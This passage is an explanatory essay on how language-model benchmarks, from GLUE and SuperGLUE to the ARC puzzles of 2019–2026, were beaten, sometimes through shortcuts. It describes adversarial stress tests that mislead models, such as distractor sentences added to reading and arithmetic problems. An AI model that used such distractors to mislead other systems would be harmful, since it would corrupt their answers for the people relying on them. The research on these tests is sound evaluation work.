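| Best early system without language-model training | 2018 | 63.7 |
| OpenAI's first GPT | June 2018 | 72.8 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 |
| A Microsoft variant of BERT | May 2019 | 83.9 |
| XLNet | July 2019 | 88.4 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 90.3 |
| People | May 2019 | 87.1 |

The human score of 87.1 is an estimate from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which described it as conservative. Nangia and Bowman hired people online, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and took the majority answer of five people on up to 500 test examples. BERT had 364,000 training examples for the question-comparison task, on which it beat people by more than 12 points. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training examples for each task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. The systems that passed 87.1 had therefore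 beaten people who had very little practice at the tasks, a lesser achievement than understanding English as well as people do.

When models had little room left to improve on GLUE, Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, in May 2019. One task gives a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. Overall, people scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE and the best version of BERT scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues thought the gap would be hard to close and expected progress to require substantial innovations in machine learning.

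T5 scored 88.9 five months later. It treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, so the same network can translate a sentence, summarise an article or answer a question. It did better than people on the two reading tasks but worse on the questions about causes, where it scored 94.8 per cent and people scored 100.

Size explains most of the improvement. Google trained five versions of T5, with 60 million to 11 billion connections, which scored 63.3, 76.2, 82.3, 86.4 and 88.9 on SuperGLUE, in order of size. In a separate experiment with a small network, training on about thirty times as much text added 2.5 points, and all of Google's other improvements together added 1.7. The SuperGLUE scores show no sign of a plateau in capability by the end of 2019.

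Other researchers questioned what the scores meant. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) pointed out that the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented a particular set of tasks as a test of general language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that the human scores on SuperGLUE were too unreliable to support claims that machines had surpassed people. Both criticisms are fair, but a more serious problem was that programs could answer many questions without the understanding the tests were meant to measure.

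### A distracting sentence

SQuAD is a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Its main score, F1, gives partial credit. If *P* is the share of the program's words that belong to the right answer, and *R* is the share of the right answer that the program included, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the right answer is "John Elway" and the program gives "quarterback John Elway", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 per cent.

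In 2017 the best program scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether the programs could tell a sentence that answers a question from one that only resembles it. Their software changed some of the words in a question, such as which division of ABC handles domestic television distribution. It then added a fake answer and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the real answer. The researchers put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph the programs read.

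One paragraph said that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a program correctly named Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

The average score of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This drop exaggerates the gap between programs and people, because the researchers tried up to five added sentences on each program and counted the worst result. When they added one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the programs averaged about 47. The programs had been picking a phrase of the right type near words that matched the question, a shortcut that usually finds the answer in ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs.

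Jia and Liang retrained one program on data that included distractors, and it learned to handle them. But it did badly again when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers.

These programs were older than BERT, so their failure does not show what the models of 2019 could do. Two experiments published in 2019 tested BERT itself.

### Inference by shared words

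In one standard test, a program is given two sentences and must decide whether the second has to be true if the first is. MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has about 393,000 training pairs. BERT got about 84 per cent of its test pairs right.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that programs were checking whether the second sentence reused words from the first. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", which reuses its words. But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and does not imply that the actor paid the judge. In MNLI's training pairs, they found 2,158 cases where this shortcut gave the right answer and 261 where it did not, so a program that relied on it would be right in 89 per cent of these cases.

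They built a test called HANS from 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first. Half of the pairs were true inferences and half were false. The false ones included these:

| First sentence | False inference |
|---|---|
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

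BERT and three other programs accepted nearly all the true inferences, but also most of the false ones. When the second sentence just swapped the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors, BERT was wrong every time. It did best on sentences with "if", where it rejected 49 per cent of the false inferences, no better than chance.

Workers hired online got only 76 per cent of the test right, and three linguists got 97 per cent. But the workers were about equally accurate on true and false inferences, so they were probably not relying on shared words.

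McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs, none from HANS itself, to the training data. Trained on this data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed. The network could represent the difference between a subject and an object, but its original training had rarely required it to use that difference.

This did not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers left true inferences from passive sentences out of the added pairs, BERT labeled all such inferences false in the test. It had apparently learned a new shortcut from the remaining false examples, treating every inference from a passive sentence as false.

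### Arguments and the word "not"

The most damaging result for BERT came from a test of everyday arguments. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and asks which assumption makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect people to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

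*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded that programs could not solve it from words and phrases alone. BERT's best score was 77 per cent, three points below that of people with no training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this score hard to believe, since nobody had given BERT the knowledge about monopolies or search engines that the questions seemed to require.

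They began by counting words. In 64 per cent of the questions, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and in those questions that assumption was right 61 per cent of the time. A program that chose it whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57.

That is better than guessing but far below 77 per cent, so BERT must have combined "not" with many weaker cues. To test this, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason. It still reached 71 per cent, although it had no argument to understand.

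They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every question with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption the right answer. If all other search engines redirect to Google, for instance, the same reason supports the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent and its median to 50, the same as guessing.

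The original comparison with people also made BERT look better than it was. Its 77 per cent was the best of 20 training runs, whose median was 71, and people with some training scored 91. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test supports that conclusion for this task and this training. It does not show that a transformer could never learn to follow an argument, because BERT had only 1,210 training questions and could easily reduce its errors by using the cues in them.

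### What GPT-2 could do without fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues agreed that existing systems were "narrow experts" and blamed training each one on a single task. They thought that a large enough model might learn many tasks just by predicting varied text. Web pages contain examples of these tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict the English words better.

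They therefore tested GPT-2 on tasks without training it further. It scored 55 per cent on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, where people score about 89. That matched or beat three of four systems trained on CoQA's more than 127,000 questions. GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight tests of word prediction. In one, the program must supply the last word of a passage, which people can do only after reading at least 50 words of context. Four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, got 46, 55, 60 and 63 per cent right, while people get more than 95.

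Other results were poor. GPT-2 gave exactly the right answer to only about 4 per cent of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. On the usual measure, its summaries of news articles were hardly better than three sentences chosen at random from the article.

GPT-2's writing impressed people most. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. But according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it repeated itself, changed topic for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do much worse on technical ones. OpenAI had selected the published samples by hand, so readers saw GPT-2 near its best.

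The company initially withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, but released it in November 2019. The decision drew a lot of attention to the model, which could write fluently about a fire but did not keep track of where the fire was.

### Assistants and chatbots

Most people knew language technology from products that worked quite differently from language models. Voice assistants such as Alexa matched each request to an action on a list that engineers had defined, like setting a timer, and then picked out the details, like the number of minutes. They were useful, but they couldn't handle most requests outside the list.

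In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, a Messenger assistant meant to handle almost any request, including booking flights and buying presents. Human contractors completed the requests that the software could not, and Facebook hoped the software would learn from them. Only about 2,000 people, all in California, had access. Facebook closed the service in January 2018, and one person familiar with it told Wired that the software had never handled more than 30 per cent of requests.

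Google Duplex had a narrower job, which was to make simple bookings by phone. In May 2018 Google played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant in a voice that sounded human, with "um" and "mm-hmm" in the right places. A year later Google told the *New York Times* that call-centre workers made about 25 per cent of the calls themselves and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the others. People thus took part in roughly 36 per cent of the calls.

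Verena Rieser, who described the feeling of plateau to the BBC, worked on chatbots. Her team at Heriot-Watt twice reached the final of Amazon's contest for university teams to build a program that could chat engagingly for 20 minutes. The 2017 winner's conversations averaged 10 minutes and 22 seconds and the 2018 winner's 9 minutes and 59 seconds, and the judges rated the two nearly the same. Two contests are too few to establish a trend, but these results gave chatbot researchers more reason to feel stuck than the GLUE scores did.

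BERT was already useful enough that Google started using it in October 2019 to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

### GPT-3 and the effect of size

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the BBC's article. It used nearly the same design as GPT-2 and also learned by predicting the next word, but it had 175 billion connections, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and learned from much more text. OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect that an increase this large would reduce prediction errors, though the cost was also growing.

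GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its connections. With 32 examples for each task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly more than a version of BERT fine-tuned on thousands of examples. On CoQA it scored 81.5 with no examples, compared with GPT-2's 55. When people judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written short news articles, they were right only 52 per cent of the time.

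GPT-2's difficulty in staying on a subject for a few paragraphs shrank mainly through scaling, but some other weaknesses persisted in GPT-3. It did no better than guessing when deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T5, which had about a sixteenth as many connections but was fine-tuned, had scored 77 per cent on this task, part of the SuperGLUE benchmark. GPT-3 also still contradicted itself in longer texts and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

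### The fall of the Winograd schemas

The sentence about the trophy and the suitcase is half of a Winograd schema. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed pairs like this as a test of common sense, because the two sentences are almost identical and a program should not be able to choose correctly from word patterns alone. In a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58 per cent of similar pronoun questions correctly.

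GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent of Winograd schemas right in February 2019, while people get more than 92 per cent. In May, Nangia and Bowman noted that no system had done better on GLUE's version of the test than giving the most common answer every time. By July the best score on that version was 90.4 per cent, a jump that Wang and colleagues attributed to a method of generating extra training examples. T5 reached 94.5 per cent in October.

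GPT-3 later got about 88 per cent of the original schemas right without this special practice, so scaling achieved much the same result. Some of the schemas were in its training text, but OpenAI found that it scored less than three points lower on the rest.

These scores were weaker evidence of common sense than the test's inventors had hoped. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems from which software had removed many that were easy to solve by word association. A system that scored 90 per cent on the original schemas scored 79 per cent on these, while people scored 94 per cent. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a program solved both problems in a pair. Under this rule, popular models that had not been trained on such problems did no better than chance. In 2022 Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Gary Marcus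 and others, accepted that machines had defeated the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

Models kept improving on the harder set as well. OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Changes in training

The failures on HANS depended heavily on how the models were trained. In a follow-up study, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the random choices in training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI, but on HANS examples that swapped the subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. MNLI scores therefore did not show whether a version relied entirely on the shortcut or often avoided it.

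In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that models with more language-model training did better on HANS because they learned more from the few counterexamples in the training data. Removing those examples took away much of the advantage, so scaling up the training could not replace them.

Assistants also needed a new kind of training. GPT-3 continued text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned versions of it on answers people had written, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of answer people ranked highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion connections to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. ChatGPT could attempt far more kinds of request than Alexa or M, without people typing its answers behind the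 scenes, but it often stated falsehoods confidently.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Language models still exploit cues of the kind that Niven and Kao found. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. A clever person might also do this by inferring the question from the options. The result therefore shows that a score can be too high, without proving that the model relied on a crude cue.

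In 2025, Chantal Shaib and colleagues reported a stranger shortcut, in which models learn to associate grammatical patterns with topics. A model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. Some people would also guess "France", because people try to make sense of garbled questions. A clearer failure is that the models' accuracy also fell when the researchers changed a question's grammar but kept its meaning.

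Distracting sentences can also still mislead language models. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to work through problems step by step, fell by more than 15 percentage points.

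In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, roughly tripled the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. A distractor had cut the average score of the 2017 programs by about half, though on a different test and with sentences designed to resemble the question. DeepSeek R1 still solved more than 95 per cent of the problems, and models have improved since, but a person would be unlikely to get a sum wrong because of such a remark.

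## The ARC test: an attempt in 2019 to measure general ability

By 2019 researchers knew that a program could score well on tests of image recognition or language by using shortcuts. François Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the popular deep-learning software Keras, thought better tests of the same kind would not be enough. Two months before the BBC's article, he argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no level of skill at a known task shows that a machine is intelligent. He had already said in 2017 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns in areas such as vision and speech. The 2019 paper offered a definition of intelligence and a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

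### Two ways to buy a skill

Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned other difficult things instead. Chollet argued that this inference fails for machines, because engineers can give a machine skill at one task without giving it the ability to learn others. They can build the knowledge in, as IBM did with Deep Blue. It beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the program and what its engineers learned from building it were of little use beyond similar board games. Engineers can also give a machine so much practice that it rarely encounters anything new.

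To illustrate the second way, Chollet described a program that stores situations, each with a suitable response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With unlimited practice at a video game, such a program could reach any level of skill while hardly generalising. He thought the deep networks of 2019 worked on much the same principle, and pointed out that ordinary players had found ways to beat OpenAI Five within days.

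The comparison was unfair to BERT, which had applied what it learned from general text to many other tasks. But Chollet left open the possibility that deep learning could do more. He wrote that its successors might generalise better, and that researchers would have to show this by measuring how much practice and built-in knowledge a system needed, rather than by beating another champion.

### The definition and the formula

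In Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less practice, and if the tasks require it to go further beyond what it practised. His formula for the intelligence *I* of a system is

*I* = average over all tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ],

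where the sum Σ covers every course of training *C* that succeeds.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ω* | How much the task matters. A measure of human-like intelligence gives no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to people. |
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| *p*(*C*) | The probability of a particular course of training that brings the system to that level |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: how far a solution must go beyond what was enough in training |
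| *P* | Priors: the relevant knowledge that the system had before training |
| *E* | Experience: the new and relevant information that it received in training |

Chollet defined the last three terms by the length of computer programs. Let *H*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest one that can use *y* for free. If *S* is the shortest program that solves the task, *M* the system before training, and *B* the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, then

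*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *M*)] / *H*(*S*) and *GD* = *H*(*S* | *B*, *M*) / *H*(*S*).

*E* adds up how much each new piece of training data shortens the part of *S* that the system still lacks, again as a share of *H*(*S*). Knowledge unrelated to the task therefore barely lowers a system's score.

In a simplified example, two systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, so a test of skill alone would rate them equal. The first system started with 20 bits of relevant knowledge and got 40 from practice, so it had to cover the other 40 by generalising. Its value for the fraction is 0.40 / (0.20 + 0.40) ≈ 0.67. The second started with 80 bits from its engineers and got 10 from practice, which left only 10 to cover by generalising. Its value is 0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.11.

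Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet meant the formula as a guide for research and accepted that other definitions could be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but it does describe efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

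### What the puzzles are like

An ARC puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but Chollet allowed three tries.

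One of the simpler puzzles uses grids of three rows and three columns. Here are two of its demonstrations and the test:

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration, before | black, black, grey | black, grey, black | grey, black, black |
| First demonstration, after | all green | all yellow | all red |
| Second demonstration, before | grey, black, black | black, grey, black | grey, black, black |
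| Second demonstration, after | all red | all yellow | all red |
| Test, before | black, black, grey | grey, black, black | black, grey, black |

Each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row: red for left, yellow for middle, green for right. The answer is a green row, then a red one, then a yellow one. A program that had only memorised whole grids could not find this answer, because the test grid is not among the demonstrations. To solve the task, a program has to work out that the rule applies to each row separately.

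Even this puzzle leaves some room for doubt about its rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) mentions software that produces extra examples of the puzzle with wider grids, in which the colour depends on which third of the row contains the odd cell. That rule also fits all the demonstrations, but a person solving the original puzzle would have little reason to think of it.

Chollet published 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 private. He avoided generating most of them with a program, since a solver might work out how the program operated and bypass the reasoning. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Chollet assumed only that solvers had the knowledge some developmental psychologists think people have from birth, which they call core knowledge. It consists of knowing that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue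 goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared, along with basic geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled what belongs on this list.

He had little evidence that people could do the puzzles. He had three people with high IQs try them, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. Solim LeGris and colleagues later tested more than 1,700 people, who on average solved 76 per cent of the training puzzles and 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles within three tries. ARC was harder for ordinary people than it was reputed to be, though almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

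### The contest of 2020

Chollet wrote that no existing technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make meaningful progress on ARC. The competition website Kaggle tested this in the spring of 2020 with a contest on 100 hidden puzzles. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, solved 21 puzzles. The organisers had been confident that nobody would solve even 20, according to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*.

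Wind's program searched through chains of 142 hand-written grid operations, such as reflecting a grid or cutting out an object, and used no deep learning. For each puzzle, it looked for chains that turned the input grids in the demonstrations into the output grids, then applied the best of them to the test grid. The number of possible chains grows from about 20,000 with two operations to 2.9 million with three and 407 million with four, so the search quickly becomes too large for rules with many steps. It also fails whenever a rule needs an operation that Wind did not include.

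In Chollet's terms, much of Wind's score came from knowledge he had built into his program, and Wind did not think the program brought AGI closer. The foundation that later ran the contests calculated that the 2020 entries together had solved 49 of the 100 puzzles. Methods that nobody regarded as intelligent could therefore solve nearly half of the hidden test, which was a serious flaw in a test of general ability.

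### From GPT-3 to o3

Language models did much worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024, although far larger networks and training sets had brought large gains on most language tests in between.

In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered more than $1m in a new contest. The winning team scored 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles. Another team scored 55.5 per cent but was ineligible because it kept its method secret. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits a technique called test-time training, in which a program makes variations of a puzzle's demonstrations, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and briefly trains its network on them before answering. The network's connections therefore change for every puzzle, whereas GPT-3's had stayed fixed.

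Jeremy Berman had similar success with a general language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports that his method scored 53.6 per cent, while the best language models got only 18 per cent by themselves. He had the model write many small programs for each puzzle, checked them against the demonstrations, and had it improve the most promising ones. Like Wind, he searched for a program that fitted the demonstrations, but he got plausible candidates from the language model instead of using a fixed list of operations.

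On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a set of 100 hidden puzzles, o3 scored 75.7 per cent with a limited amount of computing and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much. ARC Prize first put the cost of the lower setting at about $20 a puzzle, which implied more than $3,000 for the higher one. In 2025 it raised these estimates roughly tenfold, to about $200 and $30,000. Chollet had estimated that paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

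OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 in this test on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. The company told ARC Prize that it had not done so with the version it released in April 2025, which scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. That version was a different model and used less computing power, so one cannot attribute the whole difference in scores to training on the puzzles. Its score was still about ten times GPT-4o's.

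Costs then fell quickly. In early 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so a score without a cost is a poor measure of the kind of efficiency that interested Chollet. Cost is only a rough measure of it, though, because his formula counts knowledge and practice, not computing.

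### Harder versions

ARC Prize renamed the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and in March 2025 released ARC-AGI-2. The format is the same, but the rules behind the puzzles take more steps to work out, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Reasoning models scored in the low single figures at first. The winner of that year's contest reached 24 per cent with a small network trained on artificial puzzles. By February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77 per cent and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower Google system, 85 per cent. The people ARC Prize had tested averaged about 60 per cent.

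ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Chollet had regretted in 2019 that solvers could not test their ideas by experiment, and the games partly address this.

If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and a program needs *a*, the program scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating people. A program that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that everyone finished every game.

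The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software through which it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, here rounded to the nearest $100, for four of the model's settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
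|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

The standard software treats every company's model alike. Between moves, it keeps only the notes that the model has chosen to write and discards its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning and condense the record of a long game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that these features made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

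News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard software, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score. The 99.9 per cent is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in use, since the adapter's features are not specific to these games and people also remember their earlier reasoning while they play. For comparing companies' models, the 62.7 per cent is better.

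With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

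The run was also expensive. Even the 99.9 per cent result cost about $340 for each of the test's 55 games, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### A real plateau, or a format that models learned

ARC has no scores from before 2019, so it cannot show that AI was slowing down then, but it can show whether the methods of the time had a ceiling. ARC Prize thinks they did. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that language models that answer without reasoning first can only recombine patterns from their training data, and says that the latest of these models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If ARC Prize is right, the test detected a real plateau, which lasted until OpenAI and others trained models to reason at length.

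The foundation has an interest in this account, since it makes ARC look ahead of its time. The format may also have added to the difficulty, because language models usually receive the grids as long strings of numbers. In 2024 the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found that the models' scores fell sharply as grids got larger, while size made much less difference to people. A model might have worked out a rule but still lost track of which cell was above which.

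The other reading is that ARC measured skill at one kind of puzzle, and models later learned that skill like any other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this as a general risk of Chollet's approach. ARC Prize itself believes this happened to some extent with the first two versions. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC's designers use for particular numbers, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. Chollet had wanted his test to exclude this kind of unlimited practice.

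Beger and colleagues tested whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. Five models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. For the puzzle with the grey cells, working backwards from a green row means putting the grey cell on the right. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. They passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles.

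Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings, and the researchers did not formally study how people would do. But the models often contradicted rules they had already written correctly as programs, which is harder to explain if they had fully understood the rules.

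The plateau of 2020 to 2024 still looks real. If OpenAI's account is right, the released version of o3 scored 53 per cent without practice on ARC puzzles, so familiarity with the format cannot explain most of the jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent. Test-time training had reached a similar score with small networks a few months earlier, so long reasoning was not the only way past the plateau. Both methods let a system do substantial work on each puzzle, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4o answered at once. Practice on similar puzzles probably explains more of the later rise to 98 per cent.

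It is harder to tell how much practice helped with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so they are harder to prepare for, but it cannot inspect a company's training data to rule out practice on similar games.

In 2019 Chollet predicted that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called this "highly speculative". The models that later passed ARC-AGI-1 did not have this ability. In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote that reasoning models could automate work mainly in fields such as programming, where they already had plenty of knowledge and where software could check their answers during training.

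## The argument that deep learning alone could not reach general intelligence

Nearly two years before Chollet published ARC, Gary Marcus argued that deep learning would not lead to AGI unless researchers combined it with other techniques. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten weaknesses of the method and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He repeated this argument when he told the BBC that the dominant methods could only go so far.

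He accepted that deep learning was very good at classification when data were plentiful and new cases resembled old ones, and he did not want researchers to abandon it. He wrote that with infinite data and computing, there might be little need for any other method. But data are always finite, and an open-ended world keeps producing cases unlike those in the training set.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

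Marcus thought that neural networks were good at interpolating, or handling new cases that lie between their training examples, but unreliable at extrapolating to cases outside that range. This was his main reason for looking beyond deep learning.

His simplest evidence came from experiments he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from their input units to their output units. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but given 1111 (fifteen) they produced 1110 (fourteen). Adding more units or layers did not help.

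The failure follows from back-propagation, the usual method of training a network. It changes the strength *w* of each connection by

Δ*w* = −*η* · *δ* · *x*,

where *x* is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection, *δ* measures how the unit at the other end affects the error, and *η* sets the size of the step. The last input digit was always 0, so *x* was 0 and the connections from that unit never changed. The last output digit was always 0 too, so the network learned to produce a 0 there every time. What it had learned about copying the other digits did not carry over, because each output unit had its own connections.

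Both "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fitted the training data, so the network's answer was defensible, but nearly everyone would choose the first rule. Engineers can make a network prefer that rule by having all the positions share connections, much as image networks do to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. However, they have to know in advance what kind of generalisation the network will need.

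Marcus invented the word "schmister" to show what he thought was missing. A schmister is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads this definition can work out whether a friend has a schmister, and can guess that their own parents probably no longer do. As a rule, it is

schmister(*x*, *y*) = sister(*x*, *y*) and 10 < age(*x*) < 21.

The letters *x* and *y* are variables, so the rule applies to any two people, including people not encountered before. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn such an abstraction from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up the pattern in "la ta ta" within two minutes and recognised it in different syllables.

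These were his ten objections:

| Objection | Marcus's explanation or example |
|---|---|
| It needs a lot of data | People can learn "schmister" from one sentence |
| It transfers little to new tasks | A system trained on Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle |
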